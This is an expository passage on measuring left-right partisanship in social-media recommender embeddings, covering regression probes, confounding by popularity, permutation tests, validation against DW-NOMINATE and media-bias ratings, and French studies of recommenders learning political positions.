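If researchers already have left-right scores for some accounts, they can look for the direction that best reproduces them. Let Φ be the table of vectors, with one row per account, and let a be the list of known scores. The method chooses

w = the direction that maximises the correlation between Φw and a

Finding the direction in an embedding that correlates most strongly with a list of partisan scores is a special case of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. With only one set of scores, it amounts to ordinary linear regression. If a and every column of Φ have a mean of zero, the direction is proportional to (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀa, where the rows of Φ are the embedding vectors and a is the list of scores. Researchers call a simple model like this a probe because it tests what information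 can be read out of the vectors.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed X's embedding and used left-right positions for 8,249 of its 26,509 users to find a partisan direction. With that direction, they could also estimate the positions of the other users. They repeated the procedure for other traits. The best correlations were 0.887 for left-right position, 0.848 for interest in news, 0.730 for popularity, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender.

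Regression also gives less weight to coordinates on which accounts in the same party differ widely, because those coordinates are poorer guides to party. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within parties, regression on party labels weights each one in proportion to the gap between the party averages divided by the variance within parties. In the worked example, both coordinates vary equally within parties, so the direction is again (0.6, 0.8). If the second coordinate had four times the variance of the first, its gap of 4 would shrink to 1, and the direction would be proportional to (3, 1).

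The difference of averages has no such protection, because it is the direction with the largest covariance with the party label, and covariance is larger for coordinates that vary a lot. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, compared methods based on correlation and covariance in simulations and on brain scans. When data were scarce, the covariance method tended to pick the direction in which the data varied most, whatever the researchers were looking for. The same should happen with a handful of politicians. Even if the two groups were chosen at random, their averages would differ most along the direction in which accounts differ most.

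Regression has to estimate one weight for each number in an account's embedding, so a 256-number embedding needs 256 weights. This is a weakness when few accounts are labelled, because the regression can then fit almost any set of labels.

### Reading off the strongest component

A third method uses no labels to find the direction. It takes the direction along which the accounts vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximises the variance of Φw

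For the four politicians in the worked example, this direction is again (0.6, 0.8), and it accounts for 88% of their variation. All three methods give the same result because the gap between the parties is large and the spread within them is equal in every direction.

In a recommender, the strongest component often reflects something other than partisanship. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) includes a proof that a table without negative entries always has a strongest component without negative entries. Such a component can't put the left below zero and the right above it. In the six-user table used earlier to explain correspondence analysis, the strongest component of the raw 0s and 1s gives all four accounts the same number because each has three followers, and the second component separates the Democrat from the Republican. Correspondence analysis avoids this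 problem by subtracting the expected values first.

A component can also capture only one side of politics. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained a recommender with 12 components on the websites that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to. One component mostly captured how far left a user was, and another how far right. Their method doesn't allow negative numbers, so left-wing users need their own component to get high scores with left-wing websites. No single component ran from left to right, but subtracting one of these two from the other would give something similar.

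Researchers still need labels to tell which component is political, just as Gaisbauer and colleagues needed expert ratings to find the left-right direction on their German map.

### When the direction measures fame

Popularity is the trait most likely to be mistaken for politics. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a recommender on film ratings and subtracted the average vector of the least popular films from that of the most popular, the same subtraction used to find a partisan direction. Films' positions along the resulting direction had a correlation of 0.99 with their popularity.

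Their explanation is that training pulls a film's vector towards the vectors of the people who watched it. A popular film has a large and varied audience, whose average vector is close to that of all users. Training therefore pulls popular films often and in the same direction, while it pulls a niche film towards its own small audience.

Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, shows that some recommenders have a reason to store popularity even with unlimited data. The analysis covers models that predict which item a user will choose out of all the items available. The ideal score of item i for user c is

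PMI(c, i) + log p(i) + a_c

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much likelier this user is to choose the item than users in general are. The term a_c doesn't affect the ranking. The term log p(i) represents the item's overall popularity, which is the same for every user. If the model has no other term for popularity, the vectors have to encode it. When Cheng gave popularity a separate term in a model of shopping data, the popularity pattern in the scores shrank by 98.6%.

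TwHIN learns to tell real links from fake ones, so its vectors depend on how Twitter generated the fakes. If Twitter picked accounts for the fake links in proportion to their popularity, famous accounts would appear as often in fake links as in real ones, and popularity would cancel out of the scores. If it picked every account equally often, the scores would still reflect popularity. Twitter mixed the two methods, so TwHIN's vectors probably contain some information about popularity, especially information that distinguishes obscure accounts from moderately well-known ones.

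Suppose that the second coordinate in the worked example tracks popularity and has nothing to do with politics. The Republicans in the sample average 6 on it and the Democrats 2, so the Republicans happen to be more famous. Subtracting the party averages counts this gap in fame as a partisan difference and gives popularity a weight of 0.8, more than the 0.6 for the political coordinate. A famous left-leaning newspaper at (−1, 8) then scores +2.3, the same as the right-leaning outlet at (3, 5).

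Choosing anchors with similar follower counts fixes this. If the researcher replaces the two Democrats with better-known ones at (−2, 5) and (0, 7), each Republican has an equally popular counterpart. The Democratic average is now (−1, 6), the difference is (3, 0) and the direction is (1, 0), so popularity no longer affects the scores. The table shows the scores after rescaling, with the party averages at −1 and +1.

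| Outlet | Original anchors | Anchors matched on popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, at (3, 5) | +0.92 | +1.67 |
| Left-leaning, at (−1, 3) | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Left-leaning and famous, at (−1, 8) | +0.92 | −1.00 |

Matching discards politicians who have no counterpart in the other party, and those who remain may be unusual. It also controls only for the traits that the researcher thought to match.

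This problem also occurs in real data. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's reconstruction, users' placements on the left-right and popularity directions had a correlation of 0.404, although no two of the traits they compared correlated above 0.34. The directions were close to perpendicular, but perpendicular directions can still give correlated placements if the cloud of accounts is stretched diagonally between them. Researchers therefore need to compare the placements as well as check the angle between the directions.

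### How well random labels fit

The four politicians in the worked example fit their direction well. The correlation between their scores and their party, coded as −1 and +1, is 0.93. To see how impressive that is, one can keep the vectors and shuffle the labels. Four accounts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. Fitting the best direction by regression each time gives these results:

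| Accounts grouped together | Correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) with (0, 3), the real parties | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| (−2, 1) with (1, 7) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| (−2, 1) with (3, 5) | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The real division gives the highest correlation of the three, but this is weak evidence. The average r² is 2/3, so even meaningless labels typically give a correlation of about 0.8.

StatProofBook's *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* proves that when labels are unrelated to the data, regression has an expected r² of d/(n − 1), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of labelled accounts. This gives 2/3 in the example, matching the table. For large n, the expected r² is close to d/n, so the correlation is about √(d/n).

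A geometric picture explains the rule. The n labels form a single arrow in a space with one dimension for each account. The d columns of the embedding span a d-dimensional slice of that space, and regression finds the point in the slice closest to the tip of the arrow. Since a random arrow has no preferred direction, on average a share d/n of its squared length lies in the slice. That share is r². (Subtracting the average label uses up one dimension, which is why the exact formula has n − 1.)

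For an embedding with 256 numbers per account, random labels would typically give these correlations:

| Labelled accounts | Correlation from random labels |
|---|---|
| 100 (the US Senate) | 1.00 |
| 535 (both houses of Congress) | 0.69 |
| 8,249 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's users) | 0.18 |

A researcher could divide the Senate by the first letter of each senator's name and find a direction that separates the two halves perfectly. Picking the best single coordinate from the existing 256 is much less likely to produce a spurious match. With 535 accounts and random labels, the best coordinate would typically have a correlation of only about 0.13 with the labels.

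Canonical correlation analysis can find strong correlations that disappear in new data when there are few people per variable. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* showed this by repeating the method of an influential 2017 study that linked patterns in brain scans to symptoms. With about 1.3 patients per variable, it found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was statistically significant, and both fell to about 0 on patients left out of the fitting.

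### Shuffling labels at full scale

Shuffling labels is called a permutation test, and it works for any number of accounts. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) describes the procedure for regression. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the model, records r², and repeats this many times. If the real r² is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher has to refit the model each time because correlations between the shuffled labels and the original direction would be close to zero, which would make almost any result look significant.

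Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shuffled their users' positions 10,000 times. For left-right position, a correlation above 0.194 had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. The formula for the distribution of r² for unrelated data in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same cut-off. The correlation Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, 0.887, is far above this, so overfitting explains very little of it. The usual correction for the number of weights lowers it only to about 0.883.

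With that many users, however, a result can be statistically significant but useless. A correlation of 0.2 would pass the test but explain only 4% of the variation in users' positions, and most of that 4% would come from overfitting.

Any test of the direction has to repeat every step that uses the labels. In the depression research, the analysts selected about 150 of some 30,000 brain measurements, choosing those that best matched the symptoms of the same patients. The original study's significance test left out this step, which made its results look stronger than they were. A researcher makes the same mistake by keeping only the politicians who separate most cleanly and then testing the direction on them.

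A permutation test can't show that the direction is political. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything else, including popularity, so a direction that measured only fame would pass if one party's politicians were more famous. Shuffling labels only among accounts with similar follower counts helps, because the shuffled labels then keep any link between party and fame. The real labels have to separate the accounts better than these shuffled labels do to pass.

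### Held-out accounts

The most direct way to check the direction is to score accounts that were not used to find it. In the worked example, the Democrat at (0, 3) scores −1.1, or −0.44 after rescaling. Without that account, the Democratic average is (−2, 1), the direction points along (4, 5) and the midpoint is (0, 3.5). The account's rescaled score is then −0.12, only just on the Democratic side, because its own vector no longer pulls the direction towards it.

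Researchers usually divide the labelled accounts into several parts, leave out each part in turn and average the results. Helmer and colleagues found in simulations that this underestimates the true correlation by about as much as the ordinary fit overestimates it. Reporting both gives a reasonable idea of the range, and a large gap between them means there are too few labelled accounts.

Unlabeled accounts can also be useful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at the users in the first and last tenth of the left-right direction and listed the accounts they followed, and the words and hashtags they used, more often than expected. This could reveal a direction whose two ends differ mainly in something like region or profession, though it can't measure accuracy.

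### Several sets of anchors

Different anchors may give a different axis. Waller and Anderson built a second partisan axis on Reddit, starting from r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald instead of r/democrats and r/Conservative. Forums' scores on the two axes correlated at only 0.55, compared with 0.90 when they did the same for age and 0.86 for gender.

They explain that Trump's online supporters behaved quite differently from traditional Republicans, so an axis based on r/The_Donald measures something closer to enthusiasm for Trump. Both axes are partisan in some sense, but a study that used only one could reach different conclusions about a particular forum than a study that used the other, without either making a technical mistake. Researchers who use more than one set of anchors can at least report which placements change.

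### Repeated training runs

Training starts from random vectors and uses random fake links, so two runs on the same follow graph give different embeddings. Much of the difference is harmless, since a rotated embedding makes the same recommendations. But a direction from one run is meaningless in another, so researchers have to find the partisan axis separately in each run and compare where accounts fall on it.

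Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their embedding ten times and aligned each result with the original using the best linear transformation. The aligned vectors shared about 85% of their variation after three passes through the data and 78% after ten. These figures are averages over all 256 dimensions, so the left-right direction could be more or less stable. Users near the centre are the most likely to change sides between runs, since a small shift can move them across.

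Twitter needed TwHIN's vectors to stay stable between versions because its other models took them as inputs and would have required retraining whenever the vectors changed too much. El-Kishky and colleagues kept changes to at most 0.05% by starting each new version from the previous version's vectors. With updates that small, a partisan direction found in one version would still work in the next, though small changes could add up over many updates. If the platform restarted training from scratch, researchers would have to find the direction again.

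## How closely do the placements match known affiliations?

A partisan axis can pass tests with shuffled labels and repeated training runs and still misplace accounts. Researchers usually check the placements against independent evidence, such as senators' voting records. For American politicians, placements based on follows match party almost perfectly, but they match the ideological order of members within each party only moderately well. For news outlets, the closeness of the match depends on whether the placements are compared with a measure of the outlet's audience or of its articles.

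### Yardsticks for politicians

Party membership is the simplest measure to compare the placements against, and hardly anyone disputes it. But nearly every legislator in the United States is either a Democrat or a Republican, so party membership can't distinguish a moderate Republican from an extreme one.

For finer distinctions, political scientists mostly use DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on the roll-call method described earlier. According to *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016), the calculation uses nearly every roll call since 1789. It skips only those in which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the votes, since a nearly unanimous vote does little to distinguish legislators from one another. It also allows for mistakes and votes cast out of character.

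Voteview's *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores* covers 11,976 legislators and almost 17 million individual votes, and its model classifies 87% of those votes correctly. Guessing that every legislator votes with the majority would get about 66% right, so the model makes a little over 60% fewer errors than that guess.

DW-NOMINATE measures voting, which is not always a good guide to ideology. Eady, Bonneau and colleagues (2024), in *News Sharing on Social Media*, give the example of the "Squad", then Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing members of Congress. DW-NOMINATE places them near the centre of the Democratic Party. A likely reason is that a left-wing member who votes against a Democratic bill for being too timid casts the same vote as a Republican who thinks it goes too far. An embedding that correctly puts Ocasio-Cortez on the far left would therefore match DW-NOMINATE less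 closely.

Roll calls are even less useful in Britain, where members of parliament (MPs) almost always vote as their party tells them to. The British study of 591 MPs therefore relied on the expert survey described earlier. The researcher contacted 133 academics, and 70 replied. The 30 MPs they placed included well-known and obscure ones, with large and small followings. The Chapel Hill survey provides similar expert placements for parties.

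Experts and social-media users both judge politicians partly by reputation. If an MP has an undeserved reputation as a radical, an expert survey and the follow graph may both place that MP too far from the centre, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

### Results for politicians

Barberá compared follow-based positions with DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on roll-call votes, for 231 members of Congress. The correlation was 0.941 in the House and 0.954 in the Senate. Within parties it was much lower, at 0.610 for Democrats and 0.546 for Republicans. Another set of scores based on roll-call votes gave similar results, so the gap is not specific to DW-NOMINATE.

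Eady and colleagues placed politicians by the news they share instead of by their followers. They counted how often 699 political figures had tweeted links to each of 220 news sites, and fit a model similar to Barberá's to those counts. The table compares their results with those from follow data.

| Placements | Yardstick | Everyone | Within the left party | Within the right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
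| Barberá, House and Senate | DW-NOMINATE | 0.94 and 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Eady and colleagues, House | DW-NOMINATE | 0.96 (both chambers) | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Eady and colleagues, Senate | DW-NOMINATE | 0.96 (both chambers) | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| British study | Expert survey | 0.96 (R² = 0.93) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The British placements look best within parties, but they include only 13 Labour and 13 Conservative MPs. With so few, the true value behind a correlation of 0.81 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95.

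The British study also used evidence that covers many more MPs. On average, the 64 Conservatives who were current or former members of the European Research Group, a hard-right faction, were clearly to the right of their party's median, and the 33 members of Labour's Socialist Campaign Group were to the left of theirs. In the final round of the 2022 Conservative leadership contest, Liz Truss's median supporter was at 1.39 and Rishi Sunak's was at 1.23, which fits the common view that Truss was the candidate of the party's right. The groups overlapped a lot, so the scale is better at describing factions than at predicting which one an MP belongs to.

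The match is weaker for some parties outside the United States. Barberá's estimates put Britain's Liberal Democrats in almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time. The estimates also put the Dutch Socialist Party, the Dutch Party for Freedom and Germany's Die Linke too close to the centre, whereas experts place all three towards the extremes.

### Results for ordinary users

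Few ordinary users have a public record of their politics. Barberá matched 2,707 American users to campaign donation records by name and location. Of the 1,649 users placed on the left, 98% had donated to Democrats, and of the 1,058 placed on the right, 90% had donated to Republicans. The users' placements correlated at 0.80 with positions estimated from their donations. The match is close, but donors are unusually committed, and a method that sorts them correctly may do much worse with people who follow only a few politicians and rarely think about politics.

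Barberá matched another 2,462 users to voter registration records in Ohio. The estimates placed most registered Republicans to the right of most registered Democrats, and people who had repeatedly registered with the same party tended to be further from the center.

To test whether the scale measures ideology or just party, Barberá calculated the median user's position in each state. These positions correlated at 0.876 with how liberal the state's residents were in opinion polls and at 0.785 with Barack Obama's 2012 vote share. The difference suggests that the scale is closer to ideology than to party loyalty, but the evidence is modest because the two are so closely linked across states.

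Eady and colleagues compared placements with the answers of 481 people who had taken a political survey, shared their Twitter names and tweeted at least five national news stories. Positions estimated from the news they shared had an average correlation of 0.73 with three survey measures: their views on issues, where they placed themselves on the ideological scale, and how strongly they identified with a party. The three survey measures correlated with each other at only 0.64 on average, so a placement can't be expected to match any one of them perfectly.

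### Why a single correlation flatters a method

The high correlations in the "Everyone" column mostly reflect the distance between the parties. Suppose two methods both place the average Democrat at −1 and the average Republican at +1, the parties are equally large, and each method independently scatters members around their party's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two methods' placements would correlate highly across everyone, even though their rankings within each party would be unrelated.

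The two methods agree on nothing except party. Their correlation is nevertheless

1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.92

because the gap between the parties contributes 1 to the variance of each set of scores and the scatter contributes only 0.09. If the methods have a correlation of ρ within each party, the overall correlation becomes

(1 + ρ × 0.09) / 1.09

which is 0.96 for ρ = 0.5 and 1 for ρ = 1. The whole range from no agreement within parties to perfect agreement fits between 0.92 and 1.

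Barberá's figures follow this pattern, with an overall correlation of 0.95 and a within-party correlation of 0.58. If the spread of members within parties, relative to the gap between the parties, is the same on both scales, party alone would produce a correlation of about 0.88. Eady and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which a program that scales politicians by the words they use was applied to social media posts. It could sort legislators by party but was much worse at ordering them within parties.

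Three separate numbers describe a method's accuracy better than one overall correlation.

Party separation is the share of Democrat-Republican pairs in which the Republican is placed further to the right. For members of Congress, a score much below 100% is a warning sign, since even crude methods do well on this measure.

Within-party rank agreement is the share of same-party pairs that the method and the yardstick put in the same order. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, Barberá's correlations imply that scores based on follows and scores based on votes put two Republicans in the same left-right order about 68% of the time, and two Democrats about 71%, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for comparing large groups but poor evidence that one particular senator is more conservative than another.

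Held-out error is the typical distance between the placement and the yardstick, on a common scale, for accounts that were not used to find the axis. The natural baseline for comparison is the error from guessing the average of each account's party. In the invented example, guessing the party average gives a typical error of 0.30, while using one method's score to predict the other's gives 0.42. The method with a correlation of 0.92 is therefore less accurate than a guess based on party alone.

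Within a party, an accurate embedding can still agree poorly with a yardstick. Yardsticks contain errors, as the Squad example shows, and members of a disciplined party may differ so little that noise in either measure hides their order. Comparing two established yardsticks with each other, as in the survey example, gives some idea of how much agreement to expect.

### Yardsticks for news outlets

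News outlets have no party membership or voting record, so researchers measure their slant either by who reads and shares them or by what they publish. An embedding built from follows measures audience slant, so its closest match is another audience measure.

One of the largest comes from registered voters. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, linked more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records by full name and location. They dropped names with ten or more matches and accepted a pair only if nobody else in the same city or state had that name. They recorded which websites these people shared between 2011 and 2022. A site's score is

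(share of Republicans who shared it − share of Democrats who shared it) / (sum of the two shares)

Suppose the panel has 400,000 Republicans and 600,000 Democrats, and 2,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats shared a site. That is 0.5% of the Republicans and 0.17% of the Democrats, which gives a score of +0.5. Raw counts would give only +0.33, because the panel has more Democrats than Republicans. The scores cover more than 129,000 websites, and Yang and colleagues stress that the scores do not evaluate content.

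The voter records have no party registration for 20 states, where 43% of the panel lives, so the main version of the scores uses a data company's estimate of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. Yang and colleagues also count quoting a tweet that contains a link as sharing the link, though people often do this to mock the article. Eady and colleagues leave these links out for that reason.

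Most content ratings come from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, which work in quite different ways. Research on bias and misinformation relies heavily on these services, as *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) points out.

AllSides rates outlets from −6 (left) to +6 (right). In an editorial review, six to nine panelists from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's recent work, and each proposes a rating. In a blind survey, members of the public rate articles without seeing which outlet published them, so the outlet's reputation can't influence them. AllSides (2025) had 543 people rate five outlets this way, including AllSides itself. Some outlets have a rating from only one reviewer, and AllSides gives a confidence level for each rating.

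Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes a score from −10 to +10 that weights an outlet's economic position at 35%, its position on social issues at 35%, the balance of its news reporting at 15% and its editorials at 15%. An outlet that scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on these measures, in that order, gets −4.25, or "left-center". Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and one editor has the final say. The scale is designed mainly for American politics, so it is a doubtful benchmark for a French or German embedding.

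According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, rate every article separately and then discuss large differences. The company has rated over 94,600 articles and episodes this way. It calculates an outlet's overall score with a secret formula that gives extra weight to the outlet's most biased and least reliable content. Two outlets with the same average article rating can therefore get different scores.

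Despite these differences, content ratings tend to agree on the order of outlets. For *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), two people coded 15 articles from each of several outlets on a scale from −5 to +5. The outlets' averages correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and 0.95 with Ad Fontes Media's. However, the ratings differed on how far outlets were from the center. The coders gave Fox News an average of only 0.63 out of 5, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 8 out of 10.

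Ratings can also change abruptly. In December 2025, AllSides tested a new review method on The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump. Six reviewers rated 15 headlines and seven articles, and AllSides (2026) moved the outlet from "lean right" to "left", with a score of −3.57. Since "lean right" begins at +1, the rating moved by at least 4.57 points on a 12-point scale. An embedding that placed The Bulwark on the left would have gone from disagreeing with AllSides to agreeing with it without any change in the embedding.

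### Results for news outlets

*Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter* (Shore, Baek and Dellarocas, 2016) contains the most direct test of follow-based placements for outlets, and its later appendix uses data from early 2017. The researchers collected 330 million follows of 186 news and political accounts. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of shared followers by the size of the smaller audience. For example, the New York Times had about 33 million followers and the conservative outlet The Blaze had about 616,000, of whom 165,700 followed both, so their overlap is 0.27. Dividing by the smaller audience avoids the distortion that differences in follower counts caused in An and colleagues' earlier measure.

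A program then looked for clusters of accounts with overlapping audiences. On the raw overlaps, such programs tended to find only two clusters, because people who follow liberal outlets also follow mainstream ones. After the researchers adjusted for audience size and removed weak links, three clusters appeared: liberal, conservative and mainstream. They used the first two to calculate each outlet's slant:

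slant = (average overlap with conservative cluster − average overlap with liberal cluster) / average overlap with all outlets

If an outlet has an average overlap of 0.30 with the conservative cluster, 0.40 with the liberal cluster and 0.34 with all outlets, its slant is (0.30 − 0.40)/0.34, or about −0.29.

This is the actual score of C-SPAN, a channel that mostly shows footage of Congress without commentary. C-SPAN probably has as little content slant as any American outlet, yet it scores slightly liberal. Shore and colleagues explain that liberals are more likely than conservatives to follow mainstream news, so even an unbiased mainstream source shares more followers with liberal outlets. The table lists some other scores.

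| Account | Slant |
|---|---|
| Mother Jones | −1.91 |
| MSNBC | −0.80 |
| New York Times | −0.54 |
| C-SPAN | −0.29 |
| CNN | −0.27 |
| Associated Press | −0.25 |
| Wall Street Journal | −0.02 |
| Fox News | +1.16 |
| Wall Street Journal opinion section | +2.26 |
| Breitbart | +2.98 |

Zero on this scale means that an outlet's audience overlaps equally with the two clusters. Someone who reads zero as "unbiased" would call C-SPAN more liberal than the Wall Street Journal's news pages. Using C-SPAN as the zero point would put CNN almost exactly in the middle and leave the order of the outlets unchanged. That order is therefore safer to compare with a benchmark than the sign of a score.

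The Wall Street Journal appears twice because its news and opinion accounts have very different followers. A researcher who compares the news account's placement with a rating of the opinion pages would record a large error even if both were accurate.

Shore and colleagues compared their scores with those that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had calculated for 119 news sites, and found a correlation of 0.79. Gentzkow and Shapiro combined a 2009 survey, in which about 12,000 internet users said whether they were liberal or conservative, with records of the sites those users visited. The two sets of data are eight years apart, and the largest disagreements involved Breitbart and the blog Hot Air, both fairly new in 2009. Breitbart had changed considerably by 2017, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real change. The gap between clearly liberal and clearly conservative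 sites also raises the correlation, as it does for politicians.

Eady and colleagues' scale, based on the news politicians share, puts outlets in a similar order. Breitbart is furthest right, followed by Fox News and then the Wall Street Journal. Reuters and the Associated Press are in the centre. The New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN are somewhat left of centre, and HuffPost and The Nation are further left. The researchers judged this order by whether it looked plausible to people who know American media, a check that can catch large errors but not small ones.

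Sharing and following can place the same people differently. When Eady and colleagues placed 10,000 politically interested users by the news they shared, many were to the left of every Democrat in Congress. When they placed the same users with Barberá's follow-based method, this large group disappeared. They argue that follows reflect how users perceive politicians, while sharing reflects what users do. Neither map is obviously correct, and agreement with party membership can't show which is better because both separate the parties well.

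Gaisbauer and colleagues used their map of 433 German MPs and 1.2 million followers to place news outlets by who shared their articles. They collected about 500,000 tweets from March 2023 that linked to 26 outlets. About 60% of the links came from users who followed at least three MPs and therefore had a position on the map.

On the left-right axis, the audiences of three national newspapers differ only gradually. People who share the Süddeutsche Zeitung are mostly left of centre, those who share the Frankfurter Allgemeine are around the middle or slightly to the right, and those who share Die Welt are a little further right. The second axis tracks scepticism towards elites and the European Union, along with support for trade protection. Die Welt is the only one of the three that circulates widely among users near the right-wing populist party AfD, while the Frankfurter Allgemeine's audience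 is much more like the Süddeutsche Zeitung's. If the placements were checked only against a left-right measure, all three would count as roughly correct and this difference would be missed.

The news magazine Focus is even harder to compare with any rating. Its articles circulate among both AfD supporters and everyone else, but the two groups mostly share different ones. A report on low water in the Rhine spread mainly in the centre and centre-left, while a critical article about a heating law spread mainly on the right. An average position for Focus would fall between the two groups and describe neither well.

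### When the yardstick and the embedding share data

Agreement with a benchmark is weak evidence if the benchmark already contains the information being tested. Gentzkow and Shapiro's scores, based on a survey and web traffic, and Shore and colleagues' scores, based on Twitter follows, both measure audiences. Their correlation of 0.79 is good evidence that audience slant is fairly stable across data sources, but it can't show that outlets placed on the left publish left-leaning articles. Yang and colleagues' scores also agree more closely with other audience-based scores than with the ratings of AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check.

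The content ratings could, in principle, also reflect audience data. According to its editorial philosophy, AllSides considers community feedback and data from academics and other groups in its final ratings, and some academic measures of media slant are based on audiences. AllSides lists the methods it used on each outlet's page, so researchers can restrict the comparison to outlets with a blind survey or an editorial review and no third-party data.

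Party labels can also affect the placements through the model's assumptions. Eady and colleagues' main model assumes that Democratic and Republican politicians come from two separate groups, each with its own average position. It separated the parties in Congress with no overlap, but it was given each politician's party. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one common group for all politicians, the parties overlapped by about 3%, so the news that politicians share is enough to separate the parties almost completely.

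Roll-call votes, voter registration and donation records are safer in this respect because they exist independently of social media. However, they cover politicians and citizens and provide no ratings of newspapers.

### A procedure for validating a new embedding

1. Decide what the placements should measure, and choose the yardstick to fit. For politicians, use votes, or expert ratings where party discipline makes votes uninformative. For outlets, use an audience measure such as Yang and colleagues' scores. Add content ratings only to find out how closely audience and content go together.
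2. Before looking for the axis, set aside a random part of the politicians from each party, and all the outlets. Don't use them as anchors, to choose between possible axes or to calibrate the scale.
3. Find the axis with the remaining accounts, then place the ones set aside. Save a dated copy of the yardstick, because Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* changes as Congress votes and the rating services revise their scores.
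4. Report party separation and, for each party on its own, rank agreement with a margin of error. Several dozen politicians per party are the minimum for the second number to mean much.
5. Convert the placements to the yardstick's scale using only the accounts that helped find the axis. Compare the error on the held-out politicians with the error from guessing their party's average. If the embedding does no better, describe it as a measure of party.
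6. List the ten largest disagreements and investigate each one. Some will be errors in the embedding, such as a famous politician whom opponents follow out of curiosity. Others will be errors in the yardstick or, as with Breitbart, real changes between two dates. Keep all of them in the reported numbers.

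## Do recommenders learn this direction without being told about politics?

A recommender is trained on what users followed, liked or shared, without party labels, voting records or expert ratings. Two research projects in France have looked for a left-right ordering inside such systems, and both found one. In the first, researchers trained a small recommender and could inspect every number in it. In the second, researchers tried to reconstruct the embedding behind X's "Who to follow" list, a far more important system that they could observe only from the outside.

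### Why predicting follows rewards politics

Suppose half of a platform's users lean left and half lean right, and users follow 30% of the politicians on their own side and 10% of those on the other. A model that ignores politics can do no better than predict a 20% chance of a follow for every pair of user and politician. Training methods like TwHIN's in effect penalize the model by −log p for each pair, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is 0.500 if the model predicts 20% for every pair. It falls about 6%, to 0.468, if the model predicts 30% for pairs on the same side and 10% for the rest.

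One number per user and one per politician are enough to get this saving. If everyone on the left has −1 and everyone on the right has +1, the formula

P(follow) = logistic(−1.52 + 0.67 θφ)

gives 30% for pairs on the same side and 10% for pairs on opposite sides. Training changes the vectors in whatever way lowers the penalty, so it tends towards numbers like these although nothing in the data explains what they mean.

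An embedding has a limited number of dimensions, however, and politics competes for them with everything else that divides users. Suppose football clubs make up 10% of the platform's accounts and politicians only 2%, and users follow 22% of the clubs from their own half of the country and 18% of the others. A regional dimension reduces the loss by only 0.00125 per pair of user and club. Averaged over all accounts, the political dimension still reduces the loss by about five times as much. The reduction grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two follow probabilities, so a dimension that captures a sharp divide over a few accounts can reduce the loss more than one that captures a mild divide over many.

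A political direction should therefore appear only where partisans follow clearly different accounts and those accounts are common enough to affect the embedding. A platform for knitting patterns might not have one. X has many political accounts, and its suggestions probably widen the partisan difference in follows. If the platform suggests like-minded accounts and users follow them, the next round of training data is more divided than the last. Faverjon and colleagues describe a loop in which opinions shape behaviour, behaviour trains the recommender, and recommendations may in turn shape opinions.

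Ramaciotti argues in *Depolarizing and Moderating Social Media with AI* that researchers should be able to isolate the political part of a recommender's calculation, because learned embeddings resemble political scientists' spatial models.

### A recommender trained on shared links

The first version of the French experiment appeared in 2023, in *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*. The researchers trained an ordinary recommender on the links that Twitter users had shared. They then compared its vectors with the users' left-right positions, which came from the politicians each user followed and were not used in training.

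*Can recommendation algorithms learn users political attitudes?*, a conference poster by Faverjon, gives some early figures from 29,373 users and 32,639 websites. The best single coordinate of the users' vectors had a correlation of only 0.27 with their left-right positions, but a linear regression on all the coordinates reached 0.62. Chance contributes very little to that result, because with so many users, a regression on even 300 coordinates would reach a correlation of only about 0.1 with random labels.

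Faverjon and colleagues published the full experiment in 2026. They started with 361,831 French users who followed enough members of parliament to have a follow-based position, and drew 40,000 of them at random. They collected up to 3,200 recent posts from each person, which gave them 23.5 million posts linking to 426,014 websites.

Their recommender works from a table R, which records how many times each user linked to each website. Training looks for two much smaller tables, P for users and Q for websites, whose product comes close to the original:

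R ≈ P Qᵀ

The model gives each user and each website 12 nonnegative numbers and predicts a user's interest in a website as the inner product of the two lists. The researchers chose 12 because, of the lengths they tried, it gave the most accurate predictions of links left out of training. The model's top ten suggestions scored 0.35 on the standard accuracy measure, compared with about 0.0001 for random guesses. The researchers describe 0.35 as in line with real systems.

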